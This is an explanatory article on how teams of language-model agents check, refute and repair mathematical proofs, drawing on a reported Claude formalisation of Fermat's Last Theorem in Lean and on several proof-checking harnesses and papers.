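# How teams of language model agents check and correct mathematical proofs

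## What does it mean for agents to check and correct a proof?

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted facts to a new statement. Large language models now write proofs at research level, and the longer projects divide the work among many agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and a task, so it can act over many steps. Some agents write proofs and others review them. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at the AI company Anthropic finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. No referee can read that much, so much depends on whether agents find and correct one another's mistakes.

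### Statements, lemmas and what rests on them

One proof of the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd integer n uses two lemmas, which are intermediate statements that a larger proof uses. Lemma A is that if n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). Lemma B is that k(k + 1) is even for every integer k, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. The theorem follows because four times an even number is a multiple of 8. A corollary is that 8 divides p² − q² for any odd p and q, since p² − 1 and q² − 1 are both multiples of 8.

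A dependency graph records which statements each proof relies on. In the example, arrows run from the corollary to the theorem and from the theorem to Lemma A and Lemma B. If any path leads back to its own start, the argument is circular. The lecture notes *Natural-Language Proof Systems* point out that following the arrows backwards from a rejected lemma gives every theorem that the rejection affects. If Lemma B is rejected, the proofs of the theorem and the corollary fail too, but Lemma A is unaffected.

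Working systems keep larger graphs of this kind. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Fermat agents later used, and shows the graph for a 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about high-dimensional cubes. The main theorem depends on three lemmas about matrices and a small helper lemma. An agent may submit the top-level proof before anyone has proved the lemmas, but that proof establishes the theorem only if the lemmas are true. A computer can therefore accept a valid top-level proof that depends on a false lemma.

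Single lemmas need checking because even a low error rate per lemma makes an error likely somewhere in a long proof. Suppose a proof has 50 lemmas, each right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent. The probability that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so roughly two such proofs in five contain at least one bad lemma. If each lemma is right with probability 0.999, the probability that all 50 are right rises to 0.95. A proof with 29,511 theorems would need an error rate of about one in 43,000 per theorem to have an even chance of containing no errors. Assuming independence is a simplification, because one wrong definition can spoil dozens of lemmas, and agents that run on the same model may make mistakes in the same places. At a given error rate per lemma, this clustering leaves more proofs free of errors and puts more errors into the rest.

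### How a proof can fail

Suppose a prover agent, whose task is to write a proof, states Lemma B as "for every integer k, 4 divides k(k + 1)". This is false as written, whatever the agent meant. The case k = 1 gives 1 × 2 = 2, which 4 does not divide. This is a counterexample, a case that meets a statement's hypotheses but violates its conclusion. The theorem still follows from the false lemma, because any number divisible by 16 is also divisible by 8. The theorem is true, but this proof does not establish it. Refuting a lemma removes its support for the results that other people or agents have built on it, but does not show that those results are false.

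Now suppose that Lemma B is true but the agent supports it only by trying k = 1, 2 and 3. The proof then has a gap, which is a step that nothing justifies. Searching for a counterexample won't help because none exists, so a reviewer has to notice that the agent hasn't covered every case. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, presented in 1993, had a gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a reviewer's question exposed it two months into the checking, and Wiles spent a year trying to close it.

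How a reviewer proceeds depends on whether it has found a false statement or a gap. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) instruct a model that reviews solutions to Olympiad problems to use two similar categories. If it finds a "critical error", it skips the steps that rely on the error and checks any independent parts of the solution. If it finds a "justification gap", it assumes the doubtful conclusion is true and checks the steps that follow. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same two categories. They don't exactly match the division between false statements and gaps, because a logical fallacy counts as a critical error even if its conclusion is true.

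A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. An agent might show that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd prime n and present this as the theorem about odd integers. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source system that writes research-level proofs, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or weakened a conclusion, and then gave a plausible proof of the altered problem. A reviewer can catch this fault only by comparing the statement with the original problem, and the QED system requires its reviewer to do so word by word.

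### Informal proofs, formal proofs and Lean

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, as in textbooks and most journals. Its readers supply what the author leaves out. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) note in *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning by language models, that even highly rigorous prose omits large amounts of logical detail. A formal proof spells out that detail in a language that lets a program check every step. People usually write formal proofs with a proof assistant. The user issues a command that stands for an inference, and the program applies it, checks it and returns whatever remains to prove.

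Lean is a widely used language and proof assistant for formal proofs. Its kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects each formal proof; *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. Lean's more elaborate automation can search for a proof by any method, but it must give the kernel a complete proof. The Lean reference manual explains that bugs in the automation therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. An author who lacks a proof can write "sorry" in its place, and a command that lists a theorem's axioms will reveal the gap, even if it is in a lemma that the theorem uses only indirectly. The kernel can also check disproofs, since a disproof of a statement is a proof of its negation. It cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

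### Who reviews whom

The harness is the software that assigns roles to the models, passes messages and stores results. Besides prover agents, most harnesses have reviewer agents, which judge a statement or a proof, usually one that another agent wrote. A harness also needs a way to split the problem, hand out tasks and decide what happens after a bad review. In QED, one agent writes the proof plan as a dependency graph, another reads failed reviews and chooses the next move, and a third gives the final verdict. One QED reviewer examines the problem statement, the citations and the overall structure, and if the structure passes, another checks the argument step by step.

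A review's independence depends on what the reviewer is shown and which model it is. A model's context is all the text available to it in one call, including its own earlier output. If a model rereads its proof in the context in which it wrote it, the reasoning that led to a mistake is still there and makes the mistake look correct. A fresh copy of the model, given only the problem and the finished proof, lacks that reasoning but has the same training, so it may well miss the same kinds of mistakes, while a different model may miss other kinds.

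An and colleagues ran into both problems while building QED. Their earliest version used separate calls to one model, and the reviewer still often missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs, though they give no counts. But later, with GPT-5.5 writing and reviewing in separate contexts under QED's more structured procedure, the reviewer accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts then accepted all 17. A fresh copy of the same model can evidently be a useful reviewer, although 17 proofs are too few to establish a low error rate.

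### From suspicion to repair

Error correction involves four separate events. Detection occurs when a reviewer flags a statement or step as suspect. Refutation shows that the suspicion is right, either by disproving a false statement with a counterexample or a proof of its negation, or by showing that a step does not follow from what precedes it. Retraction withdraws a statement, proof or verdict that someone had put forward or accepted. Repair puts something sound in its place, whether a corrected statement, a missing argument or a different proof of the theorem.

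An episode on the Prove2Me platform shows nearly the whole sequence. Chen and colleagues report that, during work on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent proposed a proof that relied on a statement named gotsman_linial. A second agent refuted the statement by disproving it, and whatever first drew its attention to the statement counts as the detection. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing boundary condition, and this version went on to complete that branch of the proof. Prove2Me never edits a published statement, so retraction there means leaving the disproved version on record, marked as such, and building on another. The second agent could refute the original only because the missing condition made it false; it could not have disproved a statement that was true but different from the intended one.

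A reviewer may also flag a sound step, so the system needs a way to withdraw the complaint. Huang and Yang include an optional stage that rereads each reported fault and deletes any that are mistaken. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, base their whole method on separating the reporting of errors from the judging of them. One component proposes as many possible errors as it can, and another decides whether each is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. They reason that finding an error requires searching the entire text, while judging a proposed error requires examining only one point.

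Refutations can rest on different kinds of evidence. An argued review is a verdict based only on the reviewer's reasoning, with no case computed and no machine check. For example, a reviewer might object to the faulty Lemma B because two neighbouring integers guarantee only one factor of 2. A computed check works out a specific case, by hand or by program. For Lemma B, a reviewer could set k = 1 and get 2. Both objections are correct, but anyone can confirm the second quickly without following an argument.

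### When the review is wrong

A false acceptance is a review that passes a false statement or a faulty proof, and a false rejection is one that rejects a true statement or a correct proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for reviewers of competition mathematics, reports a false acceptance in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only one input and the reviewer, Seed-OSS-36B, marked the step correct. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports both kinds of mistake among 17 solutions that were inspected by hand because an automated checker and GPT-5.4 disagreed on them. The checker had passed 10 solutions that left out an important step and rejected 2 that validly reused a pattern of argument. Disagreements are a poor basis for estimating error rates because they exclude mistakes that both models make.

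Some reviews yield no judgement, for instance because the call to the model failed. These are abstentions, and a harness that counts them as approvals will accept some incorrect proofs because of technical failures.

The two error rates have different denominators. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty proofs that it passes. Plain accuracy can hide both: if one candidate proof in 20 is correct, a reviewer that rejects everything is right 95% of the time and useless. Nie and colleagues instead calculate what the errors cost when a human expert must read every proof that the automated reviewer passes. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, r the false-rejection rate and a the false-acceptance rate. For each correct proof that survives, the expert reads on average

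1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r))

proofs. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.05, a reviewer that passes half of the faulty proofs leaves the expert 11 to read for every correct one. If it passes a tenth of them, the expert reads 3.

### Where the corrections could come from

When a team of agents catches a false lemma, the model's training, its instructions or the organisation of the system may be responsible. Training covers everything that shaped the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Asperti and colleagues describe the usual stages as pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on examples of the desired output, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward, such as a proof that a proof assistant accepts. Instructions are the text that sets the model's task, how strict it should be and what it should do when it finds a fault. Organisation,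 which the harness controls, covers which agent reviews which, what each can see, what tools it has, how many reviews a proof must pass and what happens after a rejection. Huang and Yang, for example, accept a solution only if it passes five reviews in a row. Requiring five reviews instead of one changes the organisation but not the model or its instructions.

These sources interact, so it is hard to credit an improvement to any one of them. Instructing a model to look for counterexamples achieves little if it cannot construct them, and a good reviewer is no use if its reports don't affect what the harness does next. The cleanest comparison changes one source and holds the others fixed. Nie and colleagues isolate the effect of training by keeping their procedure and replacing the component that judges proposed errors with a further-trained copy of the same model. Huang and Yang keep their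 models fixed but change instructions and organisation together, so their results cannot separate those two. In the projects that Chen and colleagues report, a newer generation of models and a new harness were introduced together, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

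## How were false statements caught in the Fermat's Last Theorem run?

The Fermat run started in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and ended at about 10 pm on 17 August, US Eastern time. In those eleven days, dozens of Claude agents proved about 30,300 theorems, or nearly two a minute, and the finished proof uses 29,511 of them. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), which is roughly 200,000 per theorem, including planning and reviewing. They used an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price.

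People contributed almost no mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who began the project, sent messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They built on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

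The agents followed a known argument that turns a supposed solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ into an elliptic curve, a cubic equation whose points can be added together. Theorems by Barry Mazur, Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, and Kenneth Ribet show that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, of a kind that does not exist. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, confirms in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof follows a 1995 exposition of this argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. He also compiled the code and counted 13.4 million lines.

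The agents could write false statements even though they were following a published proof. That proof is informal, and the agents had to break it into thousands of smaller statements that no one had written down before, each with all its hypotheses. For example, a mathematician who reads "isomorphism" in a paper knows from the context which structure the map preserves. In Lean, the agent has to specify that structure, and if it forgets, the statement may be false even though the theorem in the paper is true.

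### Cards on the Prove2Me platform

Work on Prove2Me is divided into cards, each of which holds one theorem statement and, later, its proof. An agent posts the statement as a node in the shared dependency graph. Chen and colleagues describe a card's main fields: an account of the statement in ordinary language, a preamble that imports the libraries and definitions it needs, and the statement in Lean. The Lean statement ends in "sorry", a placeholder for the missing proof, because an agent can post a card long before anyone proves the theorem.

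The platform accepts a new card if it compiles, which shows that the statement is well formed but not that it is true. The false version of Lemma B, that 4 divides k(k + 1) for every integer k, would compile. Other agents could then immediately import it in a proof-sketch, Chen and colleagues' name for a proof that relies on other cards. Once every statement that a sketch imports has been proved, the platform marks the sketch's own statement as proved too, which can in turn complete sketches higher in the graph. In the Fermat run, the final theorem was marked as proved within seconds of the last open statement.

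An agent proves a card by submitting a Lean file that contains no "sorry" or new axioms and whose theorem exactly matches the card's statement. Agents submit disproofs the same way, and can discuss their work in a shared channel. On the public platform, where anyone's agent may post, Chen and colleagues expect some cards to be false, ill-defined or hallucinated. Their remedy is for people to audit the goal, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas, while agents add the other lemmas without an audit.

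This keeps the goal safe, since a false card can never get a valid proof and nothing that depends on it can be completed. But a prover agent can still waste hours on a card that has no proof while other agents write sketches that import it. With thousands of cards open to dozens of agents, it is worth checking whether a card is true before anyone tries to prove it. This matters less for the small helper lemmas, of which the finished proof has about 533,000. Each is local to one proof file, so a false one would spoil only one attempt.

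DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where Peng and his colleagues built Prove2Me, says earlier attempts at the theorem failed because they lacked such a shared graph.

### Checking that a statement is true as written

In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. To check a statement as written, the reviewer agent has to judge the Lean text with exactly the hypotheses it contains, even if the author had another in mind and left it out.

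One review from the second night shows what this involved. The agents were proving that no elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a rational point of order 19, meaning a point that gives zero when added to itself 19 times and not before. Their argument turned the question into one about a specific curve,

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

The reviewer took the formulas that were supposed to lead to this curve, substituted them into the equation and expanded both sides. The two sides agreed as long as a certain denominator was not zero. The reviewer then checked the list of rational points. For the point (5, 9), the left side is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. The point (5, −10) also gives 90 on both sides. These calculations show that both points lie on the curve, but not that they are the only rational points apart from the point at infinity. For that, the reviewer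 relied on its memory of published results by John Cremona, who tabulates elliptic curves.

Some reviews included no computed case. On Day 7, Claude reviewed another agent's statement about modular curves before the platform accepted it. Claude derived the statement from a result in a paper by Ribet, which it quoted from memory and was "fairly confident" of, and passed it. The derivation depends on Claude having remembered the result correctly, and its recollections were not always right. On Day 8, an agent had proposed a test case for Ribet's argument that depended on the class number of a certain four-dimensional number system. The agent gave the class number as 2, but Claude at first remembered it as 1. By a standard formula, each class contributes a fraction of the form 1/n, with n a whole number, and the fractions add up to (11 − 1)/24 = 5/12. There must be more than one class, because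 5/12 does not have the form 1/n. Claude noticed the mismatch, recalled two special curves that correspond to the classes, and settled on 2. The two classes contribute 1/4 and 1/6, which add up to 5/12.

Claude also looked at why a statement had the hypotheses it had. A statement that it was preparing to prove on Day 7 compared two families of 2 × 2 matrices in arithmetic modulo a prime p, and assumed that p is not 2. The statement supplied only the traces of the matrices (the sums of their diagonal entries), but the proof needed the determinants as well. For a 2 × 2 matrix A,

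det A = ((tr A)² − tr(A²)) / 2,

so the traces determine the determinants whenever division by 2 is possible. Modulo 2 it is not, and the hypothesis rules out exactly that case.

Agents also had to check estimates of difficulty. On Day 4, Claude examined a lemma that another agent had labelled as a few days' work and found that its proof would need Ribet's theorem, which the project estimated at the time would take months. The lemma was not false, but an agent that trusted the label would have started a much larger job than it expected.

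### The published record

Almost everything known about the errors in the run comes from Anthropic's timeline, which quotes passages from Claude's reasoning and written updates. Claude chose most of the passages, either because they came at important moments or because its reaction was notable. Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

Neither the timeline nor the announcement gives the number of statements that agents reviewed, the number they found false or the number of wrong verdicts. The only indications of quantity are the words "usually" and "several". Anthropic published the proof files without the agents' notes, so the files don't provide these counts either. Two figures in the timeline have explanations other than errors. About 800 theorems that agents proved are missing from the final proof because they went unused, though their proofs are valid. The running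 total of theorems also drops on Day 7, which Anthropic attributes to a rewiring of the dependency graph.

Such a record cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because a collection of notable moments will tend to include striking catches and leave out routine approvals, and it would omit any mistake that no one noticed. The individual episodes still show how particular errors came to light. For three of the five below, the timeline also includes enough mathematics for a reader to check that the correction was right.

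### Day 3: a claim about denominators

On Day 3, another agent pointed out that Claude's planned proof of a step about modular functions relied on a false claim. Modular functions have enough symmetry that each can be written as a series in a single variable q. The claim was that every function in a certain family has coefficients with bounded denominators, meaning that for each function, multiplying by a single whole number clears the fractions from all its coefficients. This is true of the best-known modular function, j, which begins 1/q + 744 + 196884q and has only whole-number coefficients, but it is not true of every function in the family.

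Claude checked the objection on a function built from j, namely 1/(pj + 1), where p is a prime. The effect is easiest to see if one keeps only the first term of j and puts 1/q in its place:

1/(p/q + 1) = q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

For p = 5, the denominators are 5, 25, 125 and so on, and no whole number is a multiple of all of them. The remaining terms of j change the numerators but do not stop the denominators from growing. In its own calculation, Claude first expanded the function in powers of pj, then saw that the result was not a valid series because j is infinite at q = 0. It factored out p/q instead, and this second calculation confirmed that the other agent was right.

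This counterexample refuted a claim inside the planned proof but left open the statement the proof was meant to establish. Claude wrote "statement maybe still true but not by our method" and dropped the approach. The timeline does not show how the other agent noticed the mistake, but it does show that Claude worked out the case before agreeing.

### Day 3: a counterexample on the affine line

At 9:20 the same evening, Claude was writing a proof plan that called a statement "false in general". Claude had no counterexample, though no other agent had objected. It considered saying only that it was unclear whether the statement was true, or that the known proof failed. Before changing the text, Claude looked for a case that would settle whether the statement was true.

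The statement was about maps into projective space. A list of functions on a geometric space X defines a map that sends each point of X to the ratios between the functions' values there. Anthropic does not print the statement, but the counterexample makes its form fairly clear. If every function in a list σ is a combination of functions in a list τ, and σ's map sends only finitely many points of X to any one place, then τ's map should do the same. This is correct when the coefficients are constant, because if τ's map sends two points to the same place, so does σ's. The version in doubt allowed the coefficients to be functions, which can vary from point to point.

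Claude first considered the projective line, which is an ordinary line with a point at infinity added. No counterexample can exist there, because the only functions defined on the whole projective line are constants, and the coefficients cannot vary after all. It then removed the point at infinity. On the remaining affine line, with coordinate u, it chose

τ = (1) and σ = (1, u).

The map from τ sends the whole line to a single point. The map from σ sends each u to the ratio 1 : u, which is different for every u. Both functions in σ, 1 and u, are combinations of the one function in τ, which is 1, with the functions 1 and u as coefficients. The hypotheses hold but the conclusion fails, so the statement is false and Claude's original wording was right.

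Claude added that the statement would be true on spaces like the projective line, but that the plan did not assume X to be such a space. Adding that one hypothesis would have made the statement true. An agent that read the weaker wording, "not clear", in the plan could reasonably have tried to prove the statement, whereas an agent that read a counterexample would know to add the hypothesis or find another way.

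### Day 9: a false statement and a finished branch

At 10:10 am on Day 9, agents found that a statement called K1 was false as written. By 12:54 pm that day, they had corrected it and proved the whole branch of the dependency graph it belonged to. Claude recorded both times in a note while checking another agent's work.

The note also records how the branch closed: a proof of P1 completed "E1 ed.3", which in turn completed "P2 v6". These labels seem to mean third edition and sixth version, so some statements in the branch had probably gone through several drafts. That would fit a platform where no one can edit a posted statement and every correction needs a new card. The earlier drafts were not necessarily all false, because an agent may also restate a lemma to make it easier to use.

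The timeline leaves out what K1 stated, who found the fault and whether there was a counterexample. It does show that a false statement deep in the project could be corrected in less than 2 hours and 44 minutes, because that time also included all the remaining proving in the branch.

### Day 11: a lemma that passed one review

On the morning of the last day, a reviewer agent passed a false lemma about "model domination". The lemma belonged to a part of the project about Cartier modules, which use linear algebra to describe certain groups. Another agent then found a counterexample. At 7:54 am, the reviewer reported its mistake in a written update and explained that the other agent had found the counterexample by "computing a case my [review] had argued instead of computed".

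A second agent reversed this false acceptance within hours, before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma, so the mistake led to little work beyond the two reviews. At least some statements in the run went to more than one reviewer. An update from the previous evening mentions a revised statement that two reviewers were reviewing.

Anthropic names only one model as the source of the run's output, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain why one agent passed the lemma and the other refuted it. The reviewer said the two agents handled the decisive case differently, and working through a case does have advantages over arguing about it. But the reviewer is the agent that made the mistake, and it gave this explanation after it knew the answer. The timeline includes neither the lemma nor the counterexample, so it is unclear whether the case was obvious to try or took some luck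 to find.

### Day 11: a cancellation on the wrong side

Another agent challenged a different lemma at 8:25 pm the same day, about 95 minutes before the run reached its goal. Claude had already approved that lemma. This time the timeline includes Claude's recheck at length, with the reasoning behind the original verdict.

The lemma dealt with abelian schemes, which generalise elliptic curves and whose points can likewise be added. For a whole number r, multiplication by r sends each point P to rP, the sum of r copies of P. Part (tf) of the lemma amounted to the claim that r can be cancelled, so that if two maps F and G into an abelian scheme satisfy rF = rG, then F = G. Claude had accepted this because multiplication by r is onto, meaning every point is r times some point.

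A circle is enough to show what is wrong. Take the real numbers modulo 1, so that 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.25, and let r = 2. Doubling is onto, because any y is the double of y/2. But x and x + 1/2 have the same double, since 2(x + 1/2) = 2x + 1 and adding 1 changes nothing. Now let

F(x) = x and G(x) = x + 1/2.

Then 2F(x) = 2G(x) for every x, although F(x) and G(x) are always at opposite ends of a diameter. Doubling is onto, but that does not justify cancelling it here.

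The condition would allow cancellation if the doubling came first. If F(2x) = G(2x) for every x, then F and G agree everywhere, because every point of the circle has the form 2x. Cancelling a doubling that comes last requires different points to have different doubles, but two different points on the circle can have the same double. Claude had used the condition in a lemma where the multiplication came last. The notation may have contributed to the error, because the Lean code lists maps in the order in which they apply, while the usual mathematical notation lists them in reverse. Even in its recheck, Claude began by repeating the faulty justification. It found the error only when it wrote out the order of the maps and the multiplication.

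The cancellation does work if F and G respect addition, meaning that F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y) and likewise for G. Then F(2x) = 2F(x) and G(2x) = 2G(x), so if 2F(x) = 2G(x) for every x, then F(2x) = G(2x) for every x. The doubling now comes first, so we can cancel it. This argument does not apply to the map G(x) = x + 1/2, because it sends 0 to 1/2 and a map that respects addition must send 0 to 0.

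Claude considered a rescue of this kind for (tf) but found that it did not apply. The lemma required its two isomorphisms, i and ib, to match up the underlying geometric spaces, but not to respect addition. One could therefore compose a map with a shift by a point whose r-th multiple is zero, just as G shifts the circle by 1/2. The result would satisfy the hypotheses of (tf) but violate its conclusion. Claude recognised this as the kind of example the objecting agent had raised.

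In the recheck, Claude judged (tf) to be false as written, but judged another part of the lemma, about the degrees of maps, to be sound because a shift does not change a degree. It wrote that its earlier review had been wrong about both the side of the cancellation and the missing assumption about i and ib, and decided to post a correction promptly. The timeline includes neither the correction nor a repaired lemma. Based on the circle, a likely repair is to require the isomorphisms to respect addition.

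At 5:51 pm, two and a half hours before this recheck, Claude had caught the same slip in its own work. It was checking a uniqueness claim about maps between groups of this kind and also reached an equation of the form rF = rG. It was about to cancel r when it saw that multiplication by r merges different points, and it wrote "Wrong side!" Its maps did respect the group structure, so it applied the multiplication before the maps, as in the rescue above, and completed the proof. The timeline does not identify the agents, so a different copy of the model may have done the recheck.

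The model could evidently recognise the mistake, so the bad review probably did not come from ignorance of the rule. At 5:51 pm Claude wrote out every composition in order, whereas the verdict on (tf) was one line long. It cited an existing card and a library lemma to support the claim that multiplication by r is onto. That claim was correct, but cancelling on the side that (tf) required depends on a different property.

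## If a computer checks the proof, what is left for reviewers?

Lean's kernel would have kept the cancellation error of Day 11 out of the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But it checks only whether each conclusion follows, so it would still have accepted any number of proofs that rely on the false lemma, and such proofs may be worthless. The false version of Lemma B, that 4 divides k(k + 1) for every integer k, implies that 4 divides 2 when k = 1. This contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent could therefore use the lemma to derive that 1,000 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and the kernel would accept the derivation. A stronger lemma makes the theorem that depends on it easier to prove, so agents looking for a decomposition that Lean accepts can easily end up with a lemma that is too strong to be true.

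In a formal project, a reviewer who catches a false lemma mainly saves work. Agents cannot tell from a failed proof attempt whether the lemma is false or only hard, so they may keep trying. Suppose a review takes a twentieth as much work as an attempt to prove a lemma, and catches 80% of the false ones. Reviewing every lemma then saves work overall if more than one in 16 is false, since 1/16 × 0.8 = 1/20. The threshold falls if other agents are building on the lemma in the meantime, and rises if reviewers often reject true lemmas.

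Review matters more when proofs are informal, because no later check will stop a false lemma that the reviewer passes. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Danus in which agents working in parallel share a graph of facts, and a separate model reviews the entries in prose. If that model passes a false claim, every other agent can use it as a fact.

About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. These retractions don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, because other mistakes may still be undiscovered. The post also warns against trusting the other papers merely because they include Lean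 code. Someone has to run certain tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and as of mid-November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

### True, but not what the author meant

One of those tests concerns the statement itself. A formal version of the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n has to spell out "odd", meaning n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Suppose the agent writes "for every integer k" instead. Then n would have to equal both 1 (from k = 0) and 3 (from k = 1), so no integer meets the condition. The formal theorem is true because it applies to no integer, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

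To catch this mistake, a reviewer has to check whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as the original. Searching for a counterexample won't expose the mistake, because the statement is true as written. Reviewers in the Fermat run usually asked whether a statement was true as written, and here the correct answer would be yes.

Faithfulness matters most for the goal theorem. A lemma has to be true and imply what depends on it, and Lean has checked both by the time the proof is finished. If the lemma differs from what its author had in mind, the proof may be less direct but is still valid. No later proof depends on the goal theorem, so none will fail if its statement is wrong.

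The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, has already produced a dispute of this kind. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, reports that mathematicians are debating whether the proof answers the original question. De Moura says the proof passed checkers that members of the community had built themselves. Those checkers can settle whether the proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves matches the original problem.

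If a trusted Lean version of the statement already exists, a program can do some of the comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe BEq+, a method that tries to prove the new statement from the trusted one and the trusted one from the new. If both proofs succeed, the two statements are equivalent, but a failure is inconclusive because the search may have missed a proof. Most research papers have no trusted Lean version, so a person or a model has to compare the prose with the code.

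### Agents that compare statements

Turing Agent, a harness developed mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives this reading to the agent that writes the formal statement. The agent looks for suitable definitions in Mathlib and a computer science library, adds any that are missing, and writes the theorem in Lean. Once the code compiles, the agent compares the Lean statement with the original text for changes in the domain, assumptions, quantifier order and conclusion, and reads every new definition in full. If it finds a discrepancy, it revises the statement and repeats both checks. The main theorem then stays fixed while other agents prove it.

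Those other agents may split a theorem into smaller claims only after Lean has verified that the claims together imply the theorem. False claims can pass that test, as Lemma B shows. Checking the meaning of every intermediate claim would take many more model calls, so the provers request a review only in doubtful cases, such as a new concept, unclear assumptions or a reformulation that might change the scope of the argument.

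Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Turing Agent separately on stating theorems and on proving them, with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying models. On 143 problems that ask for a faithful statement of a result in theoretical computer science, nearly all of its statements compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful. Lean accepted most of the 54 to 61 unfaithful statements as well formed, so compilation is weak evidence of faithfulness. On 248 theorems whose formal statements were already given, the system proved about 83% at the first attempt. The two sets contain different problems, so the percentages don't show that stating a theorem is harder than proving it.

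The agent is supposed to return a statement only after its own review has passed it, so the review presumably accepted most of the unfaithful statements by mistake. Turing Agent still did substantially better than the same models writing statements directly or working inside two general coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code. That comparison covers the whole harness, so it does not show how much the review contributed.

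The researchers then turned to OpenAI's October collection. Of its 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 22 lacked a complete Lean proof, and the paper presents three that Turing Agent completed. One needed about a hundred auxiliary claims. The agents had to fill in missing arguments and sometimes departed from the original ones. For example, a proof might need a number at least as large as two nonnegative numbers, A and B. The original proof might use the larger of the two, while the agent uses A + B + 1, which makes the later inequalities easier for Lean to prove automatically. A formal proof obtained this way confirms the theorem but not necessarily the original argument for it.

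*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that no agent should judge its own output. Its harness keeps the whole project in one Lean file, the blueprint, where each lemma appears in both Lean and ordinary mathematical prose. One agent drafts the blueprint, leaving out every proof. A second, the Target-Reviewer, compares three versions of each goal theorem: the statement that the human researchers supplied, the prose in the blueprint and the Lean code. It cannot see the source proof or edit the file. If the versions differ, it files a report, a third agent repairs the file, and the Target-Reviewer checks again.

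The harness sends agents to prove the lemmas only after the goal statements have passed. Zhang and colleagues regard a valid proof of the wrong theorem as the most wasteful failure, since the work on every lemma proved for it is lost. A separate program keeps the Lean code and the prose from gradually diverging. It compares the graph of dependencies in the code with the graph of references in the prose and rejects any change that makes the two differ.

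In three runs on two recent papers, which cover four problems posed by Paul Erdős, LeanMarathon proved all seven goal theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems differ in much more than the Target-Reviewer, so the result does not show how much that agent contributed. The count of proved theorems and lemmas measures whether the proofs are complete, which Lean can determine. It does not give the Target-Reviewer's rate of false acceptance, which is needed to compare that agent with Turing Agent's self-review.

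### When the checker has a bug

A kernel is itself a program, and a bug may let it accept a proof of a false statement. Logicians call a system sound if that cannot happen. People found and fixed several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, some with the help of language models. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. That bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from a source that may be dishonest.

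A more serious bug did affect comparator. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, did not have that bug, but it had an unrelated flaw that its developers had only just fixed. Lean's notes therefore advised users who must guard against malicious proofs to update both programs. A second kernel gives less protection if it has its own bugs, because one proof might exploit the bugs in both kernels.

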